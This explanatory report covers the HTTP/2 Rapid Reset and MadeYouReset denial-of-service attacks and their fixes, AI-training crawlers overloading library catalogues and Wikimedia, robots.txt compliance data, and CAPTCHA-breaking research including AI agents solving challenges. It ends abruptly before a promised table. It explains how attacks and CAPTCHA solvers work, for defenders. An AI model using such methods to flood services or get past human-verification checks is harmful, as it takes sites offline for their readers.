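Under the older HTTP/1.1, a connection carries requests one after another, and the responses come back in the same order. According to Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023), when a user leaves a half-loaded page, the browser must either wait for responses it no longer needs or close the connection and open a new one. Browsers work around this by keeping up to six connections open to the same site.

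HTTP/2 lets many requests share one connection. Each request and its response form a numbered stream, so the two ends can sort out pieces of different streams that travel mixed together. Because this lets a client easily start a lot of work at once, the server caps how many streams the client may have open at the same time. The HTTP/2 standard recommends a cap of at least 100. If the cap is 100 and a client with 100 open streams tries to open another, the server refuses the new one and continues with the rest.

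A client may also cancel any stream by sending a short message called a reset, which leaves the connection and the other streams open. For example, if someone scrolls quickly through a page of photographs, the browser can cancel the ones that have left the screen so that the next ones load sooner.

The client does not have to wait for the server to confirm a cancellation. *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks*, from Akamai, another large protection company, explains why. The connection delivers data in the order the client sent it, so the server reads the reset before the next request. A client with 100 open streams can therefore cancel one, leaving 99, and immediately open another without exceeding the cap.

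### Why the cap did not limit the work

The cap limits how many requests are open at once, so it limits their rate only indirectly. If the cap is *N* and each request stays open for *T* seconds, a client can send at most *N*/*T* requests per second on one connection. With a cap of 100 and answers that take a tenth of a second, the limit is 1,000 requests per second. If the client cancels every request immediately, *T* falls almost to zero, and the only remaining limit is how fast the client can send. Cloudflare's engineers tried this on an unprotected test server with a cap of 100. One packet from the client contained 525 requests, and the server recorded no violation.

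This does harm because many servers could not drop a cancelled request as quickly as clients could cancel it. Large sites usually put a proxy in front, which accepts requests and passes them to other machines, and those machines may already be working when the cancellation arrives. If a client sends and cancels 10,000 requests per second, and the site still works on each one for 50 milliseconds, about 500 jobs are in progress at any moment (10,000 × 0.05), while the server's count of open streams stays close to zero.

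A server does some work even for a request it abandons early. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, gives the example of writing a log entry for each request, whether or not the server answers it. Amazon compared the attack to calling someone repeatedly and hanging up as soon as they answer. Unlike hanging up, though, cancelling a request leaves the connection open, so the client can send the next one without setting up a new connection. Google's engineers stress this advantage for the attacker in a passage quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare, Google and AWS Disclose HTTP/2 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023).

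### The attacks of 2023

Cloudflare first noticed unusually large attacks on 25 August 2023. Google and AWS saw them at about the same time, and the three companies announced the flaw together on 10 October, after warning the makers of web server software. CISA's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023) dates the attacks to August through October. Each company published the highest attack rate it measured on its own network.

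| Company | Peak, requests per second | Its earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 398 million | 46 million |
| Cloudflare | 201 million | 71 million |
| AWS | 155 million | not given |

*Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) describes the new attack as 7½ times larger than the one in 2022, although its figures for the two attacks give a ratio of about 8.7. The two-minute attack contained more requests than Wikipedia had article views in all of September 2023.

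Cloudflare was more worried by the botnet's small size than by the attack's peak. It estimated that the botnet had about 20,000 machines, so each sent an average of about 10,000 requests per second. Cloudflare estimates that the entire web normally handles one to three billion requests per second, so the botnet produced the equivalent of 7% to 20% of the web's usual traffic and aimed it at a few targets. At the same rate per machine, a botnet of a million machines would have produced ten billion requests per second.

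The peak was one of many large attacks. In *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks*, Bourzikas counted 184 others that beat Cloudflare's earlier record of 71 million requests per second, and more than 1,100 above 10 million. AWS stopped over a dozen Rapid Reset attacks in two days at the end of August.

All three companies sell DDoS protection and reported that theirs had withstood the attacks. Cloudflare's account is the most useful because it also describes what went wrong. Requests to Cloudflare pass through a chain of proxies. The first decrypts the traffic, and the second looks up each customer's settings and applies the filters against application-layer attacks. Cloudflare could therefore block a hostile request only after it reached the second proxy. On some servers the link between the two proxies filled up, and legitimate visitors got an error page.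 The filter was again behind a full link, but this time the link was inside the defender's own data centre.

About 1% of requests failed in this way during the first wave, with peaks of around 12% for a few seconds on 29 August. Customers could not see these errors on their dashboards because the second proxy wrote the logs, and the failed requests never reached it. The filter did keep most of the hostile requests from reaching the customers' own servers, which was its purpose.

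### Counting cancellations

Cloudflare's fix was to count the resets that a client sends on each connection and to close the connection when the client abuses them. In 2019, after researchers found other flaws in HTTP/2 servers, the company had already begun counting the resets that its own servers sent in response to clients' errors. It reasoned that a client with many errors is either broken or malicious, and that closing the connection is right in both cases.

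eSecurity Planet's *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* quotes an example threshold from Google, under which a connection becomes suspect once it has carried more than 100 requests and the client has cancelled more than half of them. The makers of NGINX, a popular web server, instead limited the number of new streams a client may open in one pass of the program's main loop to twice the cap. With a cap of 100, a client could open up to 200 streams in one pass, however many it cancelled.

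None of these rules depends on whether the client is human. A price-comparison bot that fetches 90 pages and waits for each answer will pass, while a person whose browser has a faulty extension that keeps cancelling requests may lose the connection. The rules measure the behaviour that does the damage, which is starting requests and cancelling them, and for this attack that is a better guide than a test for bots. It is also harder to fake, because a bot can easily copy a browser's name and headers but can't stop cancelling requests without giving up the attack.

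### Where to set the limit

Browsers cancel requests too, so the limit on cancellations cannot be zero. If a browser requests 150 images for a photo gallery and the reader scrolls straight to the bottom, it might cancel 80 of them. Google's example rule would flag that connection because 53% of its requests were canceled.

A more lenient threshold gives attackers more room, and it is possible to calculate how much. If a client cancels a share *c* of its requests immediately, only the remaining 1 − *c* stay open long enough to count towards the cap, so the highest rate on one connection rises from *N*/*T* to *N*/((1 − *c*)*T*). With the same cap of 100 and answers that take a tenth of a second, this gives:

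| Share of requests a client may cancel | Highest rate on one connection |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000 per second |
| 50% | 2,000 per second |
| 90% | 10,000 per second |
| 99% | 100,000 per second |

A threshold of 50% lets an attacker at most double the rate the cap would otherwise allow. At 90%, one connection could carry requests as fast as an average machine in the 2023 botnet sent them. The formula ignores the first 100 requests, which Google's rule exempts. An attacker can keep opening new connections to get around the rule, but each one takes time to set up, and many new connections from one address are easy to notice.

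The rate of cancellations distinguishes readers from attackers better than the share of requests cancelled. The gallery reader might make 80 cancellations in five seconds, or 16 per second, while each machine in the 2023 attacks made thousands per second. An operator could therefore set a limit of a few hundred per second, which almost no reader would reach. Cloudflare says its own rule doesn't affect legitimate cancellations, but it hasn't published the threshold or the number of connections closed by mistake.

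Cloudflare published one mistake from its response to the attacks. Its engineers lowered the cap on open streams to 64, not knowing that many browsers save time by sending requests before the server tells them its cap, which they assume will be 100. A page such as an image gallery can make a browser send 100 requests at once. Cloudflare's servers reset the 36 above the new cap, the counter from 2019 treated those resets as the client's errors, and the server closed the connection, so the whole page failed to load. Cloudflare raised the cap to 100 as soon as its engineers understood the cause.

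Either defence alone would have been tolerable. The lower cap alone would have made the browser resend 36 requests, and without that cap there would have been no errors for the counter to count. The lower cap also had little benefit, since Cloudflare itself explains that no value of the cap can stop Rapid Reset.

Another way to handle mistakes is to reduce the harm they do. Cloudflare's IP Jail system collects the addresses taking part in a very large attack and stops them from connecting to the site under attack. It takes a few seconds to become fully effective, but the 2023 attacks reached full strength almost immediately. Cloudflare therefore extended the penalty so that a jailed address also can't use HTTP/2 on any other site behind Cloudflare for a while. Visitors who share that address with a hijacked machine can still reach those sites over HTTP/1.1, which does not permit this attack,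 though pages load slightly more slowly. The penalty has to be short because this botnet, like Aisuru, changed addresses quickly.

### MadeYouReset

On 13 August 2025, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University disclosed MadeYouReset, an attack that gets around the simplest fix for Rapid Reset. The HTTP/2 standard requires a server to reset a stream when the client makes certain errors on it. A client can therefore send a valid request and then deliberately make such an error, so that the server cancels the stream itself. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, many servers then count the stream as closed while they continue to work on the request. The client can open another stream immediately, as in Rapid Reset.

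A server that counted only the resets it received would have counted none, because the server itself sent them all. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-8671* describes the result as resets "without triggering abuse counters". CERT/CC advises makers of server software to limit the resets a server sends as well as those it receives. Cloudflare had been counting the resets its servers sent since 2019, and Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) confirm in *MadeYouReset* that the flaw did not affect its systems.

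Other servers were not vulnerable because their makers had limited the work itself. The web server in the standard library of Go, a programming language, limits how many requests it handles at once, queues the rest, and closes the connection if the queue grows too long. A cancelled request counts toward that limit until the work on it ends, no matter who cancelled it. The makers of HAProxy, a widely used proxy, told CERT/CC that they likewise enforce the limit on the streams for which the program has set aside resources. The developers of Envoy, another proxy, tested their 2023 fix and found that it also stopped the new attack.

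These cases suggest that counting client resets defends against only one method of attack. A limit on unfinished work would have covered both attacks from the start. But that limit is harder to add to a system whose proxy forwards requests to other machines and then stops tracking them, and such systems had the most trouble with Rapid Reset.

Engineers disagree about whether to blame the protocol. Cloudflare wrote in 2023 that Rapid Reset abused an underlying weakness in HTTP/2, and that every modern web server was vulnerable to it. When MadeYouReset was disclosed in 2025, the working group that maintains the HTTP standards replied that it was "an implementation issue" and that nothing in the protocol prevents a correct defence. Go's server is evidence for the working group's view, since it withstood the attack without any change to HTTP/2. The standard also includes a warning to programmers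 to monitor features that clients could abuse and to set limits on them. But its cap on open streams looks like a limit on work, and a great many programmers independently mistook it for one.

MadeYouReset did much less harm than Rapid Reset. Fewer servers were vulnerable, and Akamai reported that nobody had observed a live attack. It also helped that researchers told the companies about the flaw first, whereas in 2023 defenders had learned of Rapid Reset from the attackers. Cloudflare learned of MadeYouReset in May 2025, and Fastly, which also delivers websites on its customers' behalf, had fixed its servers by 2 June, ten weeks before the public announcement. Apache Tomcat and Varnish, two programs that many organisations run on their own servers, released or listed fixed versions on the day of the announcement, but these protect only the operators who install them.

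### The floods of December 2025

Web-request floods have returned to their 2023 size, though Cloudflare has not reported any new flaw in HTTP/2. On 19 December 2025, the Aisuru-Kimwolf botnet began a campaign against Cloudflare and its customers. According to Cloudflare (2026), the campaign included 189 very large floods of web requests and 713 attacks with extreme volumes of bits or packets. The web floods averaged 54 million requests per second and peaked at 205 million, which is 2% above Cloudflare's 2023 peak and about half of Google's. Cloudflare's two reports on 2026 give no higher figure.

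The size of the botnet had changed far more. Aisuru-Kimwolf had an estimated one to four million devices, 50 to 200 times as many as the botnet of 2023. If all of them took part, each sent about 50 to 200 requests per second, compared with 10,000 in 2023. We would expect this if the repairs had removed the shortcut and attackers needed more machines to make up the difference. The evidence is weak, because probably only part of the botnet took part in any one attack, and cheap television boxes may be slower than the machines used in 2023.

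The total volume of hostile web requests has kept growing. *Record-Breaking 100 Million RPS DDoS Attack Exploits HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2023) reports that Cloudflare blocked 8.9 trillion in the third quarter of 2023, when Rapid Reset was at its height. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion, an average of about 1.8 million per second. The record attacks add little to these totals. Google's two-minute attack would have contained fewer than 50 billion requests even if it had stayed at its peak of 398 million per second throughout.

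Kiner and April advise site owners to set their own rate limits even if they use a protection company. When Google's network absorbs most of an attack of hundreds of millions of requests per second, millions per second can still reach the customer. Rate limits work well against machines that each send 10,000 requests per second, but less well against machines that each send 50, because a browser may send that many in the first second of loading a page full of images. A token bucket large enough to allow that burst also allows the same burst from each bot.

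## A university library catalogue overloaded by web crawlers

In December 2024, the library catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill began to fail under searches from many thousands of household internet addresses. Rate limits hardly helped, because a typical address sent only about ten requests a minute and stopped after a few minutes. The searches came from crawlers, bots that fetch web pages in bulk. Their operators probably wanted the catalogue's contents and didn't mean to take it offline.

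The library's IT staff learned of the problem on 2 December, when colleagues reported an error message about a full queue. *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) reports that the catalogue handles about 100 searches at once in a busy period, and the logs now showed 500 or more. Two days later, the catalogue received 648,861 requests from 22,861 addresses, according to *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025), written by the staff who defended it. That is an average of 7.5 requests a second, and 28 per address over the day. Google's record attack of 2023 peaked at about 50 million times that rate. The catalogue struggled with so few requests because many were elaborate searches that kept the server busy for a long time.

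### Blocking addresses and throttling

The library had dealt with simpler crawlers that spring. They sent very large numbers of requests from single addresses, or a few neighbouring ones, at commercial cloud providers. Some, including ClaudeBot from the AI company Anthropic, gave their names in the user-agent string, the text a program uses to identify itself to a server. When the staff banned one address, the traffic often moved to the next, so they set up fail2ban, a program that reads the server's log, blocks addresses whose requests match a pattern, and lifts each block after a set time. Bans of a few hours proved too short, so the staff lengthened them with each offence, from one day up to a year. This caught crawlers that gave their names, and it probably affected few readers.

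The crawlers in late 2024 sent an ordinary browser's user-agent string and connected through home internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast. Identical requests arrived at the same moment from unrelated addresses, so the staff suspected that the crawlers were using residential proxies, which relay traffic through household connections.

Blocking by name was useless against them, so the staff tried throttling, blocking addresses that sent more than 80 requests in five minutes, and later more than 60. Each limit worked briefly, until the traffic came back slightly slower. Ten requests a minute adds up to 50 in five minutes, just under the lower limit. A limit of 30 would have stopped this traffic, but it would also have blocked a reader who clicks every nine seconds.

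### Counting search facets

The staff found a better sign when Jason Casden, who runs the library's software development, watched the searches scroll past. He told Panitch that many of them used 15, 20 or 25 facets, whereas a reader might use up to half a dozen. Facets are the filters beside a list of search results, such as language, subject or date of publication. The subjects were also odd, with searches that combined "Finnish" and "music" rising from 15 in all of November to 11,329 on 4 December.

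The crawlers may have produced these combinations without anyone choosing them. Each facet on a results page is usually a link, and a crawler that follows every link will add one facet after another. If a catalogue offers 30 facets that can each be on or off, it has 2³⁰, or about a billion, different results pages, all built from the same records. This would also explain why the crawlers spent days fetching the same records by different routes. Google wrote that month that such filters are by far the most common cause of the complaints it receives about excessive crawling.

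On 5 December, the staff began to ban any address that sent two searches with too many facets. They set the limit between 8 and 12 facets, depending on traffic. They exempted the campus network and the university's VPN, which students and staff use off campus. The rule banned 700 addresses in half an hour and 16,000 in two days.

| | Week before the rule | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3,604,924 | 673,031 |
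| Addresses | 207,351 | 220,110 |
| Requests per address | 17 | 3 |

Requests fell by 81% although the number of addresses rose slightly. Each new address could send only a search or two before the ban took effect.

The bans worked for nearly a month according to Casden and colleagues, or for a week according to Panitch. Then the crawlers returned, using fewer facets per search and more addresses. In five months, one reader complained about the facet limit, though others it blocked may have given up without complaining.

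As more of the traffic came from neighbouring addresses, the staff extended each ban to the block of 256 addresses containing the offending address. They also lowered the facet limit and banned on the first offence. Banning one crawler could now block 255 other addresses, some of which may have belonged to readers.

### Regional bans, a firewall and a browser check

The traffic then moved to East Asia, mostly China, and the staff could ban large networks at once. When that was not enough, they briefly banned every address in China, reasoning that the catalogue was down anyway, so the ban would do readers there little harm. Panitch writes that the catalogue never went down entirely. If so, the ban shut out some people who could have used it. The traffic moved to Brazil almost immediately and, once the staff had blocked Brazil, to other parts of South America and Europe.

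Casden and colleagues suggest a milder measure for the future, in which a busy server serves its home region first and everyone else as capacity allows. A historian in Nairobi would then get a slow page instead of an error. They acknowledge that this still conflicts with librarians' commitment to open access, and that a library might have to exempt its research partners abroad.

In early 2025, the university put a commercial web application firewall in front of the catalogue to inspect each request before it reached the server. This firewall also rated how trustworthy each client seemed. The catalogue was stable for nearly a month, long enough for the library to license the firewall for a year. Then large numbers of bots began to get through. The vendor's AI-based detector seemed to stop them, but it would have more than doubled the price. The firewall also ran outside the campus network,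 so the staff couldn't write a rule to slow outside traffic without slowing people on the VPN. The staff don't report how many readers the firewall turned away.

The staff finally added Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that checks a visitor's browser, usually without asking the visitor to do anything. They applied it only to searches with facets, at most once a day per client, and again exempted the campus and the VPN. The load returned to normal within hours. A few outages still occurred, and they ended when the staff brought back the facet bans, which suggests that some crawlers could pass the browser check. In the first four months, Turnstile caused trouble for legitimate users twice.

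Stopping the first wave of December took at least seven people most of a week, and many libraries don't have that many people to assign.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

Most websites save work by caching, which means keeping a copy of a page after serving it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia, keeps copies in regional data centres close to its readers. If a regional centre has no copy of a page, the request goes to a core data centre, which takes more resources. The core data centre may have to supply an article only once for 10,000 readers in the same region, but if a crawler fetches 10,000 obscure articles, it may have to supply every one.

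Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, estimated that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, the kind that reaches the core data centres. Humans therefore made the other 65% of page views and at most 35% of the expensive traffic. The ratio per page view is

(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 3.4

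so a bot's page view caused, on average, about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

This is a rough figure. According to Petrillo and Müller in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, the 65% covers bots that use any of the foundation's access points, and some of those don't produce page views. The ratio also depends on how many bots pass as readers. If bots really made half of all page views, the ratio would fall to about 1.9.

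The extra load also leaves less room for sudden surges of readers. Between January 2024 and early 2025, the bandwidth used to download images and videos from Wikimedia grew by 50%, mostly because of scrapers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say Wikimedia could normally have handled such a surge.

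Caching helps a library catalogue less than it helps Wikipedia, which has a limited number of articles and can cache the popular ones. A catalogue with a billion possible results pages can cache only a tiny fraction of them, and a crawler may never request the same page twice.

### How many collections have the problem

Chapel Hill's experience was common. In April 2025, the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University's law school, sent a short survey to mailing lists for people working with online museum and library collections. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports replies from 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania, along with follow-up interviews, nine live and eight by email. Thirty-nine institutions had noticed an increase in traffic. Of these, 27 attributed it at least partly to bots, seven thought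 bots might be responsible, three did not think bots were responsible, and two could not tell. Thirty-two institutions were taking measures against bots.

As Weinberg acknowledges, these numbers don't measure how common the problem is among all collections, because institutions in trouble had more reason to answer. The survey questions also covered bots in general, while the report's summary attributes the growth to bots that gather AI training data. Some respondents saw bots but had no trouble with them.

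According to the interviews, few institutions had monitored bots, and many learned of them only when their site failed. One had turned down a proposal for better monitoring the year before because of the cost. One collection normally received about 500 visits a day, but about once a month it received about 10,000 in a day. Another was overloaded for about three minutes every day. A company that hosts collections for others had raised its fees by 10%.

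Several institutions had also tried blocking by region. Some blocked all traffic from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. One noticed a surge from Dublin and blocked only the visitors there whose user-agent strings weren't properly configured. This spared most people in Dublin, but it wouldn't stop crawlers that copy a browser's string, as those at Chapel Hill did.

Protection services also made mistakes. One collection's Cloudflare filter classified a school as a bot. The collection had no way to exempt an individual address, so it could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare. The person who described this believed that only a small share of such errors led to complaints.

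Crawlers were still causing outages in late 2026. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reports that crawlers were slowing or crashing academic library sites. In December, EPFL's *Infoscience facing AI bots* (2026) described several months of massive bot traffic that had disrupted the Swiss university's archive of research publications.

### Telling crawlers from readers

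A visitor to an online collection typically looks at an object for six to eight seconds and then follows one link or leaves, according to Weinberg. A crawler tries to download every version of every image on the page and follows all the links at once. A site can detect this difference only if it knows which requests come from the same client. When a crawler spreads its requests over 200,000 household addresses, each address may send only a few requests that look like ordinary clicks. The facet rule worked at Chapel Hill because one or two searches were enough to identify a crawler.

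Wikipedia's traffic counts show how easily crawlers can pass as people. The site recorded unusually high numbers of human visitors in May and June 2025, many of them apparently from Brazil. Heise's *Wikipedia*, a news report, describes how the Wikimedia Foundation then updated its detection system and reclassified its traffic from March to August. The foundation found that a large part of the increase came from bots designed to avoid detection. That finding depends on the foundation's own classifier, so about all anyone can say is that such traffic is probably automated.

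In an earlier case, readership of the Dutch Wiktionary seemed to jump. A Wikimedia Foundation analyst explained on Phabricator, the foundation's bug tracker, that the requests all came from desktop Chrome in a few countries and rose and fell with traffic the system had already labelled as automated. The system had probably caught some of the bots and counted the rest as people.

Researchers who use these figures sometimes add their own filters. For an analysis of data from December 2025, the Pew Research Center supplemented Wikipedia's own filtering by excluding pages that got less than 5% of their views from mobile devices. This filter removes pages whose view counts are probably inflated, but because it uses only totals, it can't identify which visitors are bots.

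Counting bots as visitors distorts a library's statistics and can affect what it buys. One collection in Weinberg's survey reported a million visits for a month, then cut the number to 125,000 after removing suspected bots. Libraries use search records to decide what to buy, and *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026) warns that a library might purchase books that only bots had searched for. In the cases reported to the American Library Association, the bots were fairly easy to spot because they searched for hundreds of authors in quick succession and spelled every full name correctly.

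### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Since 1994, site owners have been able to tell each crawler which pages it may fetch and which it should leave alone by listing them in a file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. Nothing enforces the file, so it works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt at Duke University. They used four versions of the file on one busy site for two weeks each. The original version allowed nearly everything. The second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed crawlers into only one section of the site, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mainly from search engines.

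The researchers measured compliance with the delay as the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. They measured compliance with the other restrictions as the share of requests that went to permitted pages, including robots.txt itself.

| Bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
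| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots, weighted average | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rules required it. Amazonbot and Applebot showed no significant change when the delay was introduced, so their high scores for that rule reflect how they already behaved more than obedience. The study also left out any bot that made fewer than five visits under any one version of the rules. A crawler that read the ban and stayed away could therefore have been excluded, which would make bots as a whole look less obedient than they were.

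In the test of the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. Others may have been impostors. For 18 well-known bots, a small number of requests came from outside the network the bot usually used. Googlebot's name, for instance, appeared on 33 suspicious requests out of 9,103. The user-agent string doesn't prove a crawler's identity, so ways for crawlers to prove it would help.

Weinberg's respondents were more pessimistic about robots.txt. Nearly all mentioned updating it, and none found that it reduced traffic much. The two findings are compatible if the worst traffic comes from crawlers that hide their names, because Kim and colleagues could compute compliance only for bots with a recognisable name. The Chapel Hill crawlers posed as ordinary browsers. The closest category in the Duke study is probably Headless Chrome, a browser without a window that scrapers often use, which almost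 completely ignored the full ban.

This also makes blocking by name risky in the long run. If a site blocks ClaudeBot because it identifies itself, other operators have a reason not to identify their crawlers.

### Is this an attack?

A denial-of-service attack is an attempt to make a service unavailable, so the crawling at Chapel Hill was probably not an attack. When the library's staff wondered whether to call it a DDoS attack, a colleague from the university's security office replied that "authorial intent does not matter". That seems right for anyone who has to keep a catalogue running, because crawlers fill the queue in the same way as an attack and the same filters apply.

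The operator's intent affects how the traffic behaves and what else might stop it. Weinberg attributes the damage to indifference and quotes one respondent who said of the bots, "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead." Early reports from libraries noted that the traffic slowed when a site went down, whereas an attacker would want to keep it down. A crawler's operator might also accept a bulk copy of the data instead of crawling, which would be no use to an attacker. Casden and colleagues say libraries would gladly provide one in any format.

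Operators who switch to new addresses and countries after every block may be worse than indifferent, since they must know that the site is refusing them. It is also possible that no one was paying attention, because a proxy service can change addresses automatically whenever requests fail. Casden and colleagues noticed that the traffic was very good at evading blocks but very wasteful at collecting data, and they suspect that someone had combined a sophisticated proxy network with a crude crawler.

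Nobody has identified who operated the crawlers. The timing and the material suggest AI training, but Casden and colleagues say they cannot prove it. There are also other motives for searching library catalogues. Stroshane's warning about searches for authors' names reproduces a page from a campaign group that searches school library catalogues for books it considers pornographic. The group asks volunteers to help where a catalogue requires a password.

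In the crawler operators' defence, the material is public, and search engines have collected it in much the same way for decades with the sites' encouragement. A developer who wants data from thousands of sites also has a good reason to write one crawler for all of them instead of learning each site's preferred method. Petrillo and Müller found that several teams inside a large company may take the same data without knowing about one another.

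Willison (2025), a software developer, sees "no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia, because it offers its content as bulk downloads. This argument is strong for text, but an editor who signs as HaeB replied to Mueller and colleagues that it fails for images, since Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. In April 2025, the foundation asked crawlers to keep their media downloads to 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying all 144 million files would take almost a year and a half, even if they averaged only one megabyte each. Mueller answered that the foundation also saw scraping of material that it did offer in bulk, so better downloads would solve only part of the problem.

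Some large companies now pay for access. *Mining the commons*, a commentary on Wikimedia's agreements with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others, acknowledges that the agreements look like a sensible and overdue way to recover costs, but raises the concern that they come close to fencing off a shared resource.

Bot traffic has kept growing, and the Wikimedia Foundation calls the change structural in its plan for 2026–27. In March 2026 it began to limit requests to its APIs, its interfaces for programs. About a third of those requests came from clients it couldn't identify. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) sets low limits for anonymous clients and higher ones for those that identify themselves, and exempts bots that Wikipedia's volunteers have approved. These rules don't require anyone to decide whether a client is human. The foundation hopes the limits won't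 affect its volunteers, but says they may slow a few tools that make requests at very high rates. Developers who need more access can ask for it.

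## CAPTCHAs and proof of work: testing whether a visitor is human

A challenge is a test that a client must pass before a site serves it. Turnstile, the browser check that brought the Chapel Hill catalogue's load back to normal, is one example. Unlike a rate limit, a challenge can work on a client's first request, which helps against crawlers that use each address only a few times.

A challenge protects a server only if setting and checking it takes much less work than handling the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agents, describes how challenges can defend against attacks that use up a server's connections, such as SYN floods. The server sends the client a puzzle and reserves resources for the connection only after checking the answer.

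Sites mostly use two kinds of challenge. A CAPTCHA sets a task that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Proof of work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation, which any computer can do.

### From distorted letters to hidden scores

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The earliest ones showed distorted letters for the visitor to type. By 2014, automated tools could read them with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Bot operators without such a tool could send the puzzles to CAPTCHA farms, where low-paid workers solve them. Websites moved on to photographs, sliding puzzle pieces and small games.

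The most widely used service is Google's reCAPTCHA. Version 2 shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When the visitor ticks it, Google uses the browser, its cookies and other signals to estimate how likely the visitor is to be human. Visitors who seem trustworthy get through at once, and the rest have to solve a puzzle, such as picking out every picture that contains a bus. Version 3 shows the visitor nothing. It gives each visit a score between 0 (probably a bot) and 1 (probably human), and the site decides what to do with low scores. Google's default threshold is 0.5.

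Hidden scoring is now the more common approach. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, checked the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites for four major CAPTCHA services and found at least one service on 35,786 sites. Two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number of protected sites must be higher, because many put the test only on sign-up or payment pages. Google has since merged both versions of reCAPTCHA into Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which keeps the same checks.

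### People and bots in 2023 and 2024

Searles and colleagues measured how long people take to solve the CAPTCHAs that websites use. They first visited 200 popular sites and found reCAPTCHA on 68. Then they recruited 1,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and gave each person ten CAPTCHAs. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing account-creation forms, and a CAPTCHA appeared each time they submitted one. A follow-up study with another 400 people measured how many give up.

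The researchers set their results beside the best bot results in earlier papers.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |

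Searles and colleagues conclude that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy. This is convincing for hCaptcha, but the table's comparison is rougher than it looks. The human accuracy figure for the tick box seems to be the share of people Google let through without showing pictures. For distorted text, the figure is how often participants agreed with one another, and average agreement rises from 65% to 85% if capitalization is ignored. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, the bot was only four percentage points more accurate than people and no faster than many of them.

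But even if such a solver only matches the human pass rate, the test is useless against bots that use it. Suppose half of a site's visitors are people, who pass 81% of the time, and half are bots, which pass 85% of the time. Then 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.81), or 51%, of the visitors who pass are bots. The site has turned away 19% of its human visitors and slightly increased the share of bots.

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, built a solver for reCAPTCHA v2 and ran it on Google's public demonstration page. They further trained a freely available image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures, covering the 13 kinds of object that reCAPTCHA asked about. In the main experiment, the bot passed all 100 runs. Earlier researchers had reported success rates of 68% to 71%, but those seem to refer to single puzzles, whereas a run in this experiment included 19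 puzzles on average.

The number of puzzles depended heavily on what Google knew about the visitor. When the bot kept the same internet address, it passed about 20 times, and then reCAPTCHA served it some 200 puzzles in a row until the researchers stopped the experiment. When they gave the bot the cookies and browsing data of a real person logged in to Google, the average fell from 8.4 puzzles per run to 2.7. A human tester under the same conditions needed 3.5, and the difference between bot and human was not statistically significant. Only one human was tested, but the pictures seem to have done little to tell the two apart, and most of the resistance came from the hidden scoring.

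### How well AI agents pass

Plesner and colleagues' bot could only recognise 13 kinds of object. An AI agent instead uses a general model to look at the screen, work out what the puzzle requires, and click or drag. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, found that the best agents still performed far worse than humans.

By 2026, good models passed common CAPTCHAs most of the time but failed about half of the unusual or heavily distorted ones. The broadest test, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models ten types of puzzle. The table shows the scores for five of those models. The harder versions covered five of the ten puzzle types, and the last column covers eight types.

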